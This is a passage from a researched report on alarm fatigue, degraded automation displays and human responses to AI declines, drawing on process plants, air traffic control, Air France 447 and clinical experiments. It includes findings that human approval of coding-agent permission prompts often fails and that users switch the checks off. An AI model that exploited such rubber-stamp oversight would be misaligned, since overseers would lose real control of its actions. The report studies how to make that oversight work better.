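Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, are the clearest cases of overload. When something goes wrong in one part of a plant, the disturbance spreads and pushes many readings out of range within minutes, causing what engineers call an alarm flood. Human Reliability's *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response* distinguishes floods from standing alarms, which operators have acknowledged but stay active and clutter the screen. Most alarms in a flood may be true, meaning the reading really is out of range, so operators can miss the important ones without having learned to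 distrust the system.

The standard case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm upset the plant that morning, and several hours later about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and ignited, injuring 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association later published guidance, now widely used in the industry, that operators should get no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running and ten in the first ten minutes after an upset. The alarms at Milford Haven came at about 25 times the rate the guidance allows after an upset.

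Even a few simultaneous alarms can be too many to use. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) describes an earlier study in which a skilled operator faced seven alarms at once and never appeared to use more than four, and often only one. The operator relied on rules of thumb about likely causes and checked selected readings. This is often a sensible way to diagnose a fault, but it means that additional alarms stop adding information well before there are 275. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) notes that safety calculations for process plants often assume, without any real justification, that operators will fail to respond properly only one time in ten.

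### Repetition

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate overload from habituation in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*. They used three and a half years of electronic health records from 112 primary-care clinicians in the United States. The software showed drug warnings and reminders about recommended care. About a third of the reminders were repeats, meaning the clinician had already received the same one for the same patient that year. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in a visit, and by a further 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

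Ancker and colleagues found no decline over time in how often clinicians accepted new reminders, although a decline would be expected if habituation were the main cause. The number of patients or visits made no difference either. Clinicians apparently struggled with several reminders in the same visit and with reminders that contained no new information. The study is observational, though, and patients who set off many reminders also tend to have more serious problems, so a clinician may have good reason to postpone a reminder about a routine test.

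Habituation has stronger support from computer security. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain imaging and eye tracking to follow people's attention to repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week but partly recovered between days, and it declined much less when the warnings kept changing their appearance. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded permission warnings less over time, and changing the warnings' appearance again slowed the decline. Habituation predicts that a changing appearance will help, but the cry-wolf effect does not, because a new colour or layout doesn't make a warning any more accurate.

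### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

Air traffic control should be another good place to find the cry-wolf effect. Controllers' software raises a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in American en-route centres were nuisance alerts.

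Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined whether false alerts make controllers ignore true ones or respond to them late. They used radar tracks from around 497 conflict alerts to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how quickly the controller responded, and whether the aircraft came closer than the rules allow (a loss of separation). 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and their aircraft did not lose separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

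This last finding shows that a count of unanswered alarms can mislead. According to *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, controllers made no response to most of the alerts in a sample from American facilities, and many of those alerts were very brief. A controller who has already turned one of the aircraft has no reason to respond when the alert sounds, so a low response count does not by itself show that controllers have stopped listening.

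Wickens and colleagues compared only five facilities, which may have differed in many ways besides their false alerts. They could also have missed a modest effect. Still, they studied professionals handling real traffic, and the result makes sense given how controllers work. Controllers watch the traffic continuously and form their own view of where a conflict is developing, so the alert is a second check. The students in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues were attending to another task and knew about the danger only through the alarm. People who can see the hazard themselves have less need to decide in advance how much to trust the alarm.

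The rate of alerts matters as well as the share that are false. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace as false. The alerts came over 11 months, or about one a day, which is too few to overload anyone. If controllers neglected the two true alerts, the likely reason would be learned distrust.

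### Which mechanism a decline can set off

The effect of a decline depends on what the person has to do next. If a doctor reads every scan alongside an AI's opinion and the AI declines, the doctor still has to read the scan but has one fewer opinion to weigh. Similarly, if an assistant declines to judge 200 of 1,000 claims, its overseer has 800 verdicts to consider. Checking the other 200 claims against sources may be tiring, but the overseer would have had to do that without an assistant. Declines that only withhold advice therefore reduce the number of signals and are unlikely to cause overload.

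The overseer may become habituated to the words "cannot tell" after seeing them 200 times. This would do little harm where each claim stays open until someone rules on it. The risk is greater if the display lets people approve a whole page at once, because they may approve the declined claims along with the ones the assistant marked as supported.

As the alarm comparison showed, the overseer can't see which declines were needless, so any distrust would be learned from how many of the declined claims turn out to have support. Suppose 180 of the 200 declined claims do. An overseer who matches effort to the share that lack support, as the students did with alarms, would examine about 20 claims carefully and approve the other 180 after a glance. If the 20 were chosen at random, they would include about 2 of the 20 unsupported claims, and the other 18 unsupported claims would go into the report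 unless a glance was enough to catch them. Cutting the number of declines in half at random would not solve this, because nine in ten of the remaining declined claims would still have support.

This example probably overstates the danger. The overseer can check each claim against its source and, like a controller watching the radar, form an independent view. Some unsupported claims will look wrong at a glance. But the example shows that people who receive few declines can become careless about approving if those declines seldom lead to a problem.

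A decline that hands over a task is more like an alarm. When an agent stops partway through its work and asks a person to take over or approve the next step, it interrupts whatever that person is doing, so the number of requests matters. If the 200 declines were spread evenly over an eight-hour day, the overseer would be interrupted every 2.4 minutes, about four times the rate that the process industry recommends for alarms during normal operation. An agent could save its requests for the end, but if it carries on in the meantime, it may build on a mistake. People don't necessarily want to wait, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points rather than at the end.

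### Approval prompts in coding agents

The largest body of data on such interruptions comes from coding agents, which write and run software for a user. These agents may stop to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. The interruption is similar to abstention, though the agent isn't declining to answer, and the user can end it with one click.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many of them click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because most commands are harmless. If 97% of the requests were safe, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%.

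To find out how often people catch a bad request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

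The drop from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, which could come from habituation or learned distrust. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has seen the same kind of dialogue many times and has approved dozens of requests without any bad result. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

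The testers also let through 83% of the early commands, so fatigue that builds up during a session can't explain most of the failures. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, or they may not have understood the commands. They were also working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. Even so, a catch rate below one in seven is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

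If the number of prompts is the problem, people should do better with fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a rough test. People from outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including emails, travel and purchases. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to decide whether to allow each action. For another group, a model let eight routine actions through, and participants decided on the other ten.

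| | Approval for every action | Routine actions pass automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 |
| Share of prompts about overreaching actions | 39% | 70% |
| Overreaching actions approved | 40% | 46% |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |

The second group had fewer prompts, and a much larger share of them deserved a refusal. Both overload and the cry-wolf effect predict that this group would approve fewer overreaching actions, but it approved slightly more. The times are what one would expect if both groups spent 12 seconds on each of the ten prompts they shared and the first group spent about three seconds on each routine one, so they don't suggest that the second group read more closely.

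Yan's experiment is a weak test of fatigue, however. Eighteen prompts in one short session may not be enough to tire anybody, and the participants had not spent months approving requests at work. Some of their approvals were also probably deliberate. In the group asked about every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. People were evidently reading at least some of the prompts and approving the unrequested actions that seemed useful.

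A third group in the same experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing whether to allow them, forbid them or be asked each time. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because people who had forbidden a kind of action never saw those prompts. But it does show that people who want to be consulted won't necessarily decide strictly when asked.

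Over longer periods, many users find ways to avoid the prompts, much as nurses do when they silence a monitor. Among the 115 software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they had become less careful. Anthropic reports that 62% of its users have at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

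Some of this may be a change of method rather than neglect. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. The share rises to over 40% among experienced users, according to a summary by CFA UK, but these users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which is closer to how controllers handle traffic. Neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate shows whether they catch as many dangerous commands this way.

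The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Fatigue may explain part of the difference, since plans come up less often, but plans also contain choices that users care about and know enough to judge. Users may reject a plan just because they want to improve it. Fatigue with permission prompts evidently doesn't make people accept everything an agent asks them to approve.

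An assistant that declines could use this difference by asking a question the overseer must check the source to answer, such as which of two sales figures a claim refers to. If it only reports that it cannot tell and shows an "approve" button, the overseer can approve the claim as quickly as a programmer approves a permission prompt. Most of these claims will be correct, so the overseer will rarely see a reason to stop approving them this way.

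## Displays that show when automation is degraded or unsure

If an assistant reports only that it cannot tell, the overseer has to guess what is missing and why. Pilots and plant operators face a similar problem when part of their automation fails. Often the rest keeps running without some functions or information, which is called a degraded mode. An assistant is in a degraded mode if it has lost its connection to the database of sources but keeps returning verdicts from memory. A decline does not necessarily mean the assistant is degraded, because a fully working assistant also declines hard questions. In both cases, people have to notice that something is missing and work out what they can still rely on.

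### Announced and silent losses

A loss is announced if the display changes in a way that people can't mistake for normal operation. For example, a fuel gauge might go blank when its sensor fails. If it froze at half full instead, the driver would have to discover the failure while driving.

*Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), a review of experiments and incidents for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a control room where the alarm panel locked up and stopped showing new alarms. The crew did not notice for over an hour. An operator found out only because a separate printer recorded an alarm while the matching window on the panel stayed dark. Operators can take a quiet panel to mean that nothing is wrong only if the panel is working, and a failed panel looks the same as a working one with no new alarms. In another incident,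 an overloaded computer at a chemical plant stopped updating the operators' screens. The operators kept moving valves while they waited for the display to respond, until the valves were fully open or fully closed, and the plant eventually had to shut down.

Missing information may also damage trust less than wrong information. At the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, two crews of reactor operators each worked through five simulated accidents, four of them with missing or incorrect readings. The crews noticed the faults in most scenarios. Usually someone pointed out a suspicious reading, and the crew compared it with other instruments or operated a valve to see whether the reading changed. Operators reported less trust in the displays when readings were wrong than when they were missing. This finding is tentative because the study had only two crews.

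Cross-checking works only if the second reading is independent of the first. Suppose a display shows the level in a tank and the flow into and out of it, but only the level and the outflow have sensors. The computer calculates the inflow from the other two. If the level sensor drifts upwards, the display will show a rising level and a matching rise in inflow, which are wrong but consistent with each other. With a sensor on the inflow pipe as well, the level would seem to rise while inflow and outflow stayed equal, and the operator could see that a reading was wrong.

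Reising and Sanderson tested this by having four groups of 11 students diagnose faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Each group had either a graphical display that emphasised relationships between readings or a more conventional diagram, with either a full or a minimal set of sensors. Only the group with the graphical display and the full set of sensors got more than half of its diagnoses right. The group with the same display and the minimal set did worst. The NRC review cautions that most experiments of this kind used students and very simple systems.

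An overseer can make the same mistake by reading the assistant's summary of a source instead of the source. If the assistant has misread the source, its summary and verdict will agree, and nothing on the screen will reveal the misreading.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 is a harder case, because the automation signalled most of the functions it lost and the crew still lost control. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the sequence from the flight recorders.

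An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In normal operation, the A330's computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the speed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes, the computers switched to backup rules without this protection, though the stall warning was still available.

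| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft and crew | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A copilot takes the controls and raises the nose | Soon sounds briefly, twice |
| 0:46 | The aircraft is climbing and losing speed | Starts to sound continuously |
| 1:40 | The captain has just returned; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | Stops after 54 seconds |
| About 2:12 | The copilot lowers the nose | Sounds again soon afterwards |
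| 4:23 | Impact | Has started and stopped repeatedly |

The stall warning stopped because its designers wanted to prevent false alarms. The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow, so the software treats their readings as invalid and turns off the warning when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots. On flight 447, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots while the angle of attack was over 40 degrees, so the warning went silent in a deep stall. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. BEA found that at least twice the copilot apparently reacted by raising the nose, which silenced it again. The crew could not tell from the silence whether the aircraft was not stalling or the computer had no valid data.

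This silence probably did not decide the outcome. The investigators judged that it was already too late to recover the aircraft when the captain returned, though the warning's stopping and starting made the situation harder for him to understand. The copilots had also failed to react to 54 seconds of continuous warning. The two brief warnings at the start may have made the stall warning seem unreliable, and crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss stall warnings as false. Another alert, for leaving the assigned altitude, had filled the cockpit with noise for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

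The aircraft's messages also didn't identify the inconsistent speed readings as the cause. Several computers had detected the inconsistency, but each reported only the consequences for its own functions, such as the loss of the autopilot or the switch to backup rules. One copilot noticed within 11 seconds that they had "lost the speeds", but neither copilot connected this with the procedure for unreliable speed readings. The message "PROT LOST" was also imprecise, because at least one of the aircraft's protections still worked.

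The flight director is a pair of bars on the pilot's display that show which way to steer. The bars vanished when the speed data became invalid and returned automatically when the data seemed good. BEA suggests that this made them more believable, since pilots could assume that any bars on the screen were valid. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, the bars reappeared and showed a slight nose-up command. Nobody knows whether the copilot followed them, but they contradicted what the warning required. An assistant that visibly declines some questions may likewise make its remaining answers more believable, whether or not they are correct.

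The investigators recommended that regulators study a dedicated warning to help crews understand such a failure, review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds, and consider requiring pilots to switch the bars back on manually.

### Showing confidence as it changes

Some automation can also display how likely it is to be right in a given case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested such a display with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence.

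Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals matter because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite manoeuvres. A pilot who knows the aid was unsure has reason to doubt the diagnosis when the aircraft doesn't recover.

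An overall accuracy figure can't show when an assistant is less reliable, because it averages over good and bad cases. An overseer who knows only that the assistant's verdicts are right 90% of the time can't tell which 200 in the batch are only 70% reliable. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) likewise argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to readjust their trust when an AI system's performance fluctuates.

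Such displays can also help car drivers. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) had 59 drivers supervise a simulated self-driving car in snow. One group saw a continuous display of the car's ability to drive itself. These drivers reported less trust in the car and divided their attention better. On average, they took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road.

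### Alarms with more than two levels

An alarm with several levels is a simpler way to show confidence. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms, which indicate how probable a problem is. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether sets of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. The likelihood alarms could help participants divide their attention between the tasks, and participants used the extra information in their decisions. The alarms did not necessarily demand more attention than ordinary ones.

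The benefit depends on what people would do with an on/off alarm. The alarm in the earlier invented example sounded 140 times, 45 of them for a real fault. Suppose a likelihood alarm splits these into 40 "likely" alarms, 32 of them true, and 100 "possible" alarms, 13 of them true. As before, ignoring a fault is as bad as ten wasted responses.

| Alarm and response | Faults ignored | Wasted responses | Total harm, in wasted responses |
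|---|---|---|---|
| On/off; operator answers 32% at random | about 31 | about 31 | about 340 |
| Two alarm levels; operator answers only "likely" | 13 | 8 | 138 |
| Either alarm; operator answers everything | 0 | 95 | 95 |

The likelihood alarm greatly helps operators who match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true, as most students did in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues. But it can make things worse for operators who already answer every alarm, by leading them to ignore the "possible" ones. With these stakes, even a 13% chance of a fault justifies a response.

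More alert levels don't necessarily help, either. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey note that in earlier experiments, people responded more selectively with three-stage systems than with on/off alarms that sound readily, and were better at telling true alerts from false ones. The researchers then compared three-stage and four-stage systems with two kinds of on/off alarm while participants handled a second task. They were concerned that people would simplify a four-stage system by treating the two lower stages alike and the two higher stages alike, which would make it work like an on/off alarm with a high threshold.

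Reducing a display's confidence levels to two makes sense when people can respond in only two ways, such as shutting down a machine or leaving it running, because only the cutoff between them matters. More levels are useful when people have an intermediate option, such as glancing at a gauge, or need to decide which of several alarms to deal with first. Different users may also need different cutoffs. Someone overseeing a medical report could check everything below "almost certain", while someone planning a quiz might accept "probably".

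An overseer can usually look up the sentence the assistant cites quickly, while searching the whole source takes much longer. A display with three levels would match three amounts of work: accepting the verdict, checking the cited sentence, or settling the claim from the full source. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", people have less reason to distinguish the levels.

### Hedged answers as an alternative to declining

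A language model can show that it is unsure by hedging its answer instead of declining. In an early test, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

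Hedging helps only if the wording matches the model's confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read models' standard explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. People overestimated less when the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence.

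*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested a display of explicit confidence levels. Its 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals with diabetes, first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six kinds of additional support. One group of 18 people saw the AI's confidence beside their own. This group's accuracy improved, but its average trust rating barely changed, from 5.2 to 5.0. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since participants were answering each question for the third time.

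The same experiment shows the main danger of giving an answer that is probably wrong. In 203 cases, participants had the right answer before the AI made a wrong suggestion, and in 94 of these they switched to a wrong one. Declining to answer can't mislead people in this way because it gives them no wrong answer to adopt.

Whether hedging or declining is better therefore depends on how people use a weak answer. Suppose the assistant gives hedged verdicts on the 200 claims it would otherwise decline. It is right on 70% of them, the overseer alone is right on 80%, and their mistakes are independent.

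| What the overseer does with the 200 claims | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Accepts every hedged verdict | 140 |
| Decides alone after a decline | 160 |
| Decides alone, then sees the hedged verdict and rechecks disagreements | about 180 |

In the last case, the overseer and the assistant agree on 124 claims and are right about 112 of them. They disagree on the other 76. If the overseer gets 90% of those right after a second look, that adds about 68 correct decisions. The hedged verdict shows which claims need a second look, but only if the overseer has already formed an opinion. A display could hide the verdict until then. This would take more of the overseer's time than a plain decline, so it makes most sense where mistakes have serious consequences.

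### What a decline should state

An assistant that declines should make clear that it is withholding a verdict. If it lists only the problems it found, the user can't tell whether an unflagged claim passed the check or was never checked. The crew of flight 447 faced a similar ambiguity when the stall warning stopped. The switch from Claude Fable 5 to an older model partway through a task was also a loss without a warning, since it was recorded only in a separate log.

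The message should also give the cause, because different causes call for different responses. An overseer can resolve an ambiguous claim by reading the source, but needs to replace an unreadable file. If one missing file affects 12 claims, one message should cover all 12, because 12 separate declines would look like 12 hard claims. Flight 447's computers instead produced many messages from a single fault.

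Finally, a "cannot tell" message must not look like a judgement on the claim. The NRC guidelines recommend that displays distinguish invalid data, which have failed a check, from unvalidated data, which the system could not check. "Not supported" and "cannot tell" differ in the same way, so they should not both appear in red with a warning triangle.

| Cause | A message that would be enough |
|---|---|
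| Ambiguous claim | "No verdict. The source gives two sales figures, and the claim could refer to either. This affects only this claim." |
| Unreadable source | "Not checked. Source 14 would not open. This affects 12 claims and does not suggest that they are wrong." |
| Database outage | "Checking stopped at claim 430. Later claims have no verdict." |
| Policy refusal | "No verdict. A rule forbids the assistant to judge drug doses. This affects nine claims." |

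The database message should appear at the top of the screen as soon as the connection fails, but the display doesn't need to flag the ambiguous claim until the overseer reaches it. The guidelines similarly recommend grading alerts by how soon the operator has to act. They also recommend displays that help people switch to a backup. For an overseer, that might be a link to the relevant page of the source.

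Assistants can't always explain accurately why they declined to answer. They can easily detect a missing file, but they may have no reliable explanation for a low confidence score. In that case, the message should report only that confidence was too low, because a made-up reason would be worse than none.

### Users who have not trained for it

Pilots practise degraded modes in simulators and have written procedures for them, yet they can still misread a confusing set of messages. Most people who use an AI assistant have neither the practice nor the procedures, so similar failures are likely when an assistant gives them a vague message. All three pilots of flight 447 had practised flying with unreliable speed readings during the 2008–2009 training season. According to BEA, the exercise followed a scenario they knew in advance, and they had no such training at high altitude. Crews in earlier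 incidents had also repeatedly failed to apply the procedure.

The successes are less certain to carry over. McGuirl and Sarter's participants were instructors who could rely on their own knowledge when the aid was unsure. A person who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar disease may have no such knowledge, in which case learning that the assistant is unsure gives them a reason to worry but no better answer. Participants in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues did become more accurate without extensive training, but both teams used short question-and-answer tasks, and neither followed people through months of work.

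Overseers do have some advantages over pilots. The crew of flight 447 had less than a minute between the loss of the autopilot and the continuous stall warning, whereas an overseer has time to read the source of a declined claim or ask a colleague. Pilots also rarely encounter a real stall warning, but an overseer may see dozens of declines a day and soon learn what the messages mean. Overseers would probably still need to practise for rare events such as a database outage.

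Overseers also need to be able to do the work without the assistant. The NRC review describes reactor crews in training who lost a computer system that guided them through emergency procedures. They went back to paper, which took three people instead of one, and coped well. But they were still used to paper because the computer system was new to them, and the reviewers expect the change to be much harder for crews who normally use the computer. An overseer who has accepted the assistant's verdicts for a year may have the same difficulty when it declines, unless some claims each week are deliberately sent without a verdict.

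## How people decide the cases the assistant declines

Developers usually use simulation to estimate how well people and an assistant will do together. They collect people's decisions on every case without AI, then count the assistant's answer where it is confident and the person's decision where it would decline. This assumes that people decide declined cases as well as they would unaided. Two experiments tested the assumption. In one, members of the public did slightly better when they knew the AI had declined, but in the other, clinicians withheld more treatments that patients needed.

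### Wildlife photographs

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from motion-triggered camera traps in the Serengeti. Wind and heat also trigger these cameras, so about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. An AI model scored how likely each picture was to show an animal, and the system declined pictures with scores in an uncertain middle range. The researchers set this range so that the system would decline about 1% of pictures, leaving people about 1,000 to review each month instead of more than 100,000.

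The team recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 declined pictures, chosen so that the model was right about half of them. Every participant saw 20 pictures with each of four messages. Participants had learned how the AI worked and practised on ten examples, but they did not know that the AI had declined all 80 pictures. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

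| What participants saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | about 66% | about 51% | 58.4% |
| Notice that the AI declined | – | – | 61.9% |
| The AI's guess | about 71% | 42% | about 57% |
| Both notice and guess | – | – | about 59% |

Telling people that the AI had declined raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, more than chance would explain. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the notice as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. They did not analyse how long people spent on each picture, so this is still a guess.

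Showing people the AI's own guess lowered their accuracy, even though the guess was right as often as it was wrong, because the same pictures tended to be hard for both people and the model. When the model was right, only 34% of unaided answers were wrong, and the guess corrected about 15% of these, raising accuracy by about 5 percentage points. When the model was wrong, 51% of unaided answers were right, and the guess changed about 17% of these to wrong ones, lowering accuracy by nearly 9 points. People therefore followed right and wrong guesses at almost the same rate, but the wrong guesses had a larger effect because there were more answers they could change. People also followed the guess more when they were less sure of their own answer.

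If people always reacted this way, showing a guess would help once it was right in more than about 63% of declined cases. The model was right on about 58% of all the pictures it declined, slightly below that threshold. In the overseer's batch of 1,000 claims, the withheld verdicts are right 70% of the time, so showing them would raise accuracy on the declined claims by about one percentage point. This is a rough guide at best, because an overseer can check a verdict against a source document, while someone looking at a blurred picture has no such source.

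The experiment also shows how easily developers can overestimate people's unaided accuracy. In the original wildlife project, individual volunteers classified about 96% of pictures correctly. Bondi's participants, when shown no message, classified 58% of the declined pictures correctly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the participants were different people and the researchers had picked the pictures so that the model would fail on half of them. But an assistant that declines hard cases will tend to leave people with cases they find hard too. The team-accuracy identity uses people's accuracy on those cases, which may be far below their average.

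The "picture only" result isn't quite unaided accuracy, either, because participants knew that an AI was involved and saw its messages on the other 60 pictures. They also earned a flat £7 however well they did. Two experts who work with the Serengeti pictures took the same test, and the notice helped both. But Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks and users.

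### Clinicians treating respiratory failure

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, ran a similar test with professionals and measured their performance before any AI was involved. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, mostly hospital doctors, with some physician assistants and nurse practitioners. The clinicians read written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which causes severe shortness of breath. Common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), each with its own standard treatment. A patient may have any combination of these, or none.

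Each clinician handled three cases alone, then six with an AI that scored each of the three causes from 0 to 100. In three of those six cases, at least one score was misleading. One group of 125 clinicians saw every score. For the other 134, the AI replaced the misleading scores with the message "the model defers to you" but still showed its other scores for the patient. Before starting the AI cases, this second group had to confirm that a withheld score meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

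The researchers then compared treatment decisions on the conditions where the AI's score was misleading.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the misleading scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment for this condition may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

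Diagnostic accuracy recovered more than treatment accuracy. Clinicians diagnosed 63% of these conditions correctly without AI, 53% with misleading scores and 62% when the AI withheld those scores. An earlier version of the paper, which used a slightly different analysis, reported 66%, 56% and 64%. In that version, missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. Its abstract reported relative increases of 18% in missed diagnoses and 35% in missed treatments, equal to 7 and 11 percentage points.

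#### Why clinicians missed more treatments

Clinicians may have read a withheld score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. When patients did have it, clinicians who saw a score wrongly calling it unlikely missed 41% of the needed treatments, and those who saw only a notice that the AI had deferred missed 42%, even though they had all confirmed that the notice was not an all-clear. Clear wording helps people understand a decline, but it may not be enough to stop them from acting on a wrong impression.

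If clinicians took a withheld score to mean "nothing there", they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did without AI. But the rate of unneeded treatment was about the same, at 41% compared with 40% without AI. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall, so this explanation remains possible.

Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible scores drew attention to the conditions they described. A doctor who sees that pneumonia is likely has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may give less thought to COPD, which has no score. A doctor could make this mistake even if they understood the notice.

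When the AI withheld scores, the rate of missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37% among clinicians who had used decision-support tools at work, but from 30% to 43% among those who had not. People may learn through practice what a decline means. But only 78 of the participants had this experience, and they also tended to be older and were more often physicians, so the difference may have another cause. The researchers did not test the difference for significance.

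Another reason for caution is that the cases without AI always came first, so some of the later mistakes could be due to tiredness or haste. But on conditions where the AI's scores were mostly right, clinicians' treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group with withheld scores.

#### How much the simulation overestimates

The researchers used the patients' actual diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 scores, and only about one in ten of these was right. This let them study how clinicians react to a decline without the results depending on how well an AI can detect its own errors. An assistant in real use would not have the diagnoses, so it would withhold many more right answers.

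People's reactions reduced the benefit even with this near-perfect selection. The estimates below combine the clinicians' accuracy on the 107 scores that were always visible with their accuracy on the 28 misleading ones.

| | Estimated accuracy over all treatment decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73% |
| Every score shown | 75% |
| Misleading scores withheld, as measured | 77% |
| Misleading scores withheld, if clinicians had decided those conditions as well as they did without AI | 79% |

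Withholding scores still gave the best result of the three arrangements the researchers tested, but the gain over working without AI was about 4 points instead of the 5.5 that the usual simulation would have predicted. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures behind them. They also give missed and unneeded treatments equal weight, so the extra missed treatments barely affect them.

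### Why the two experiments differ

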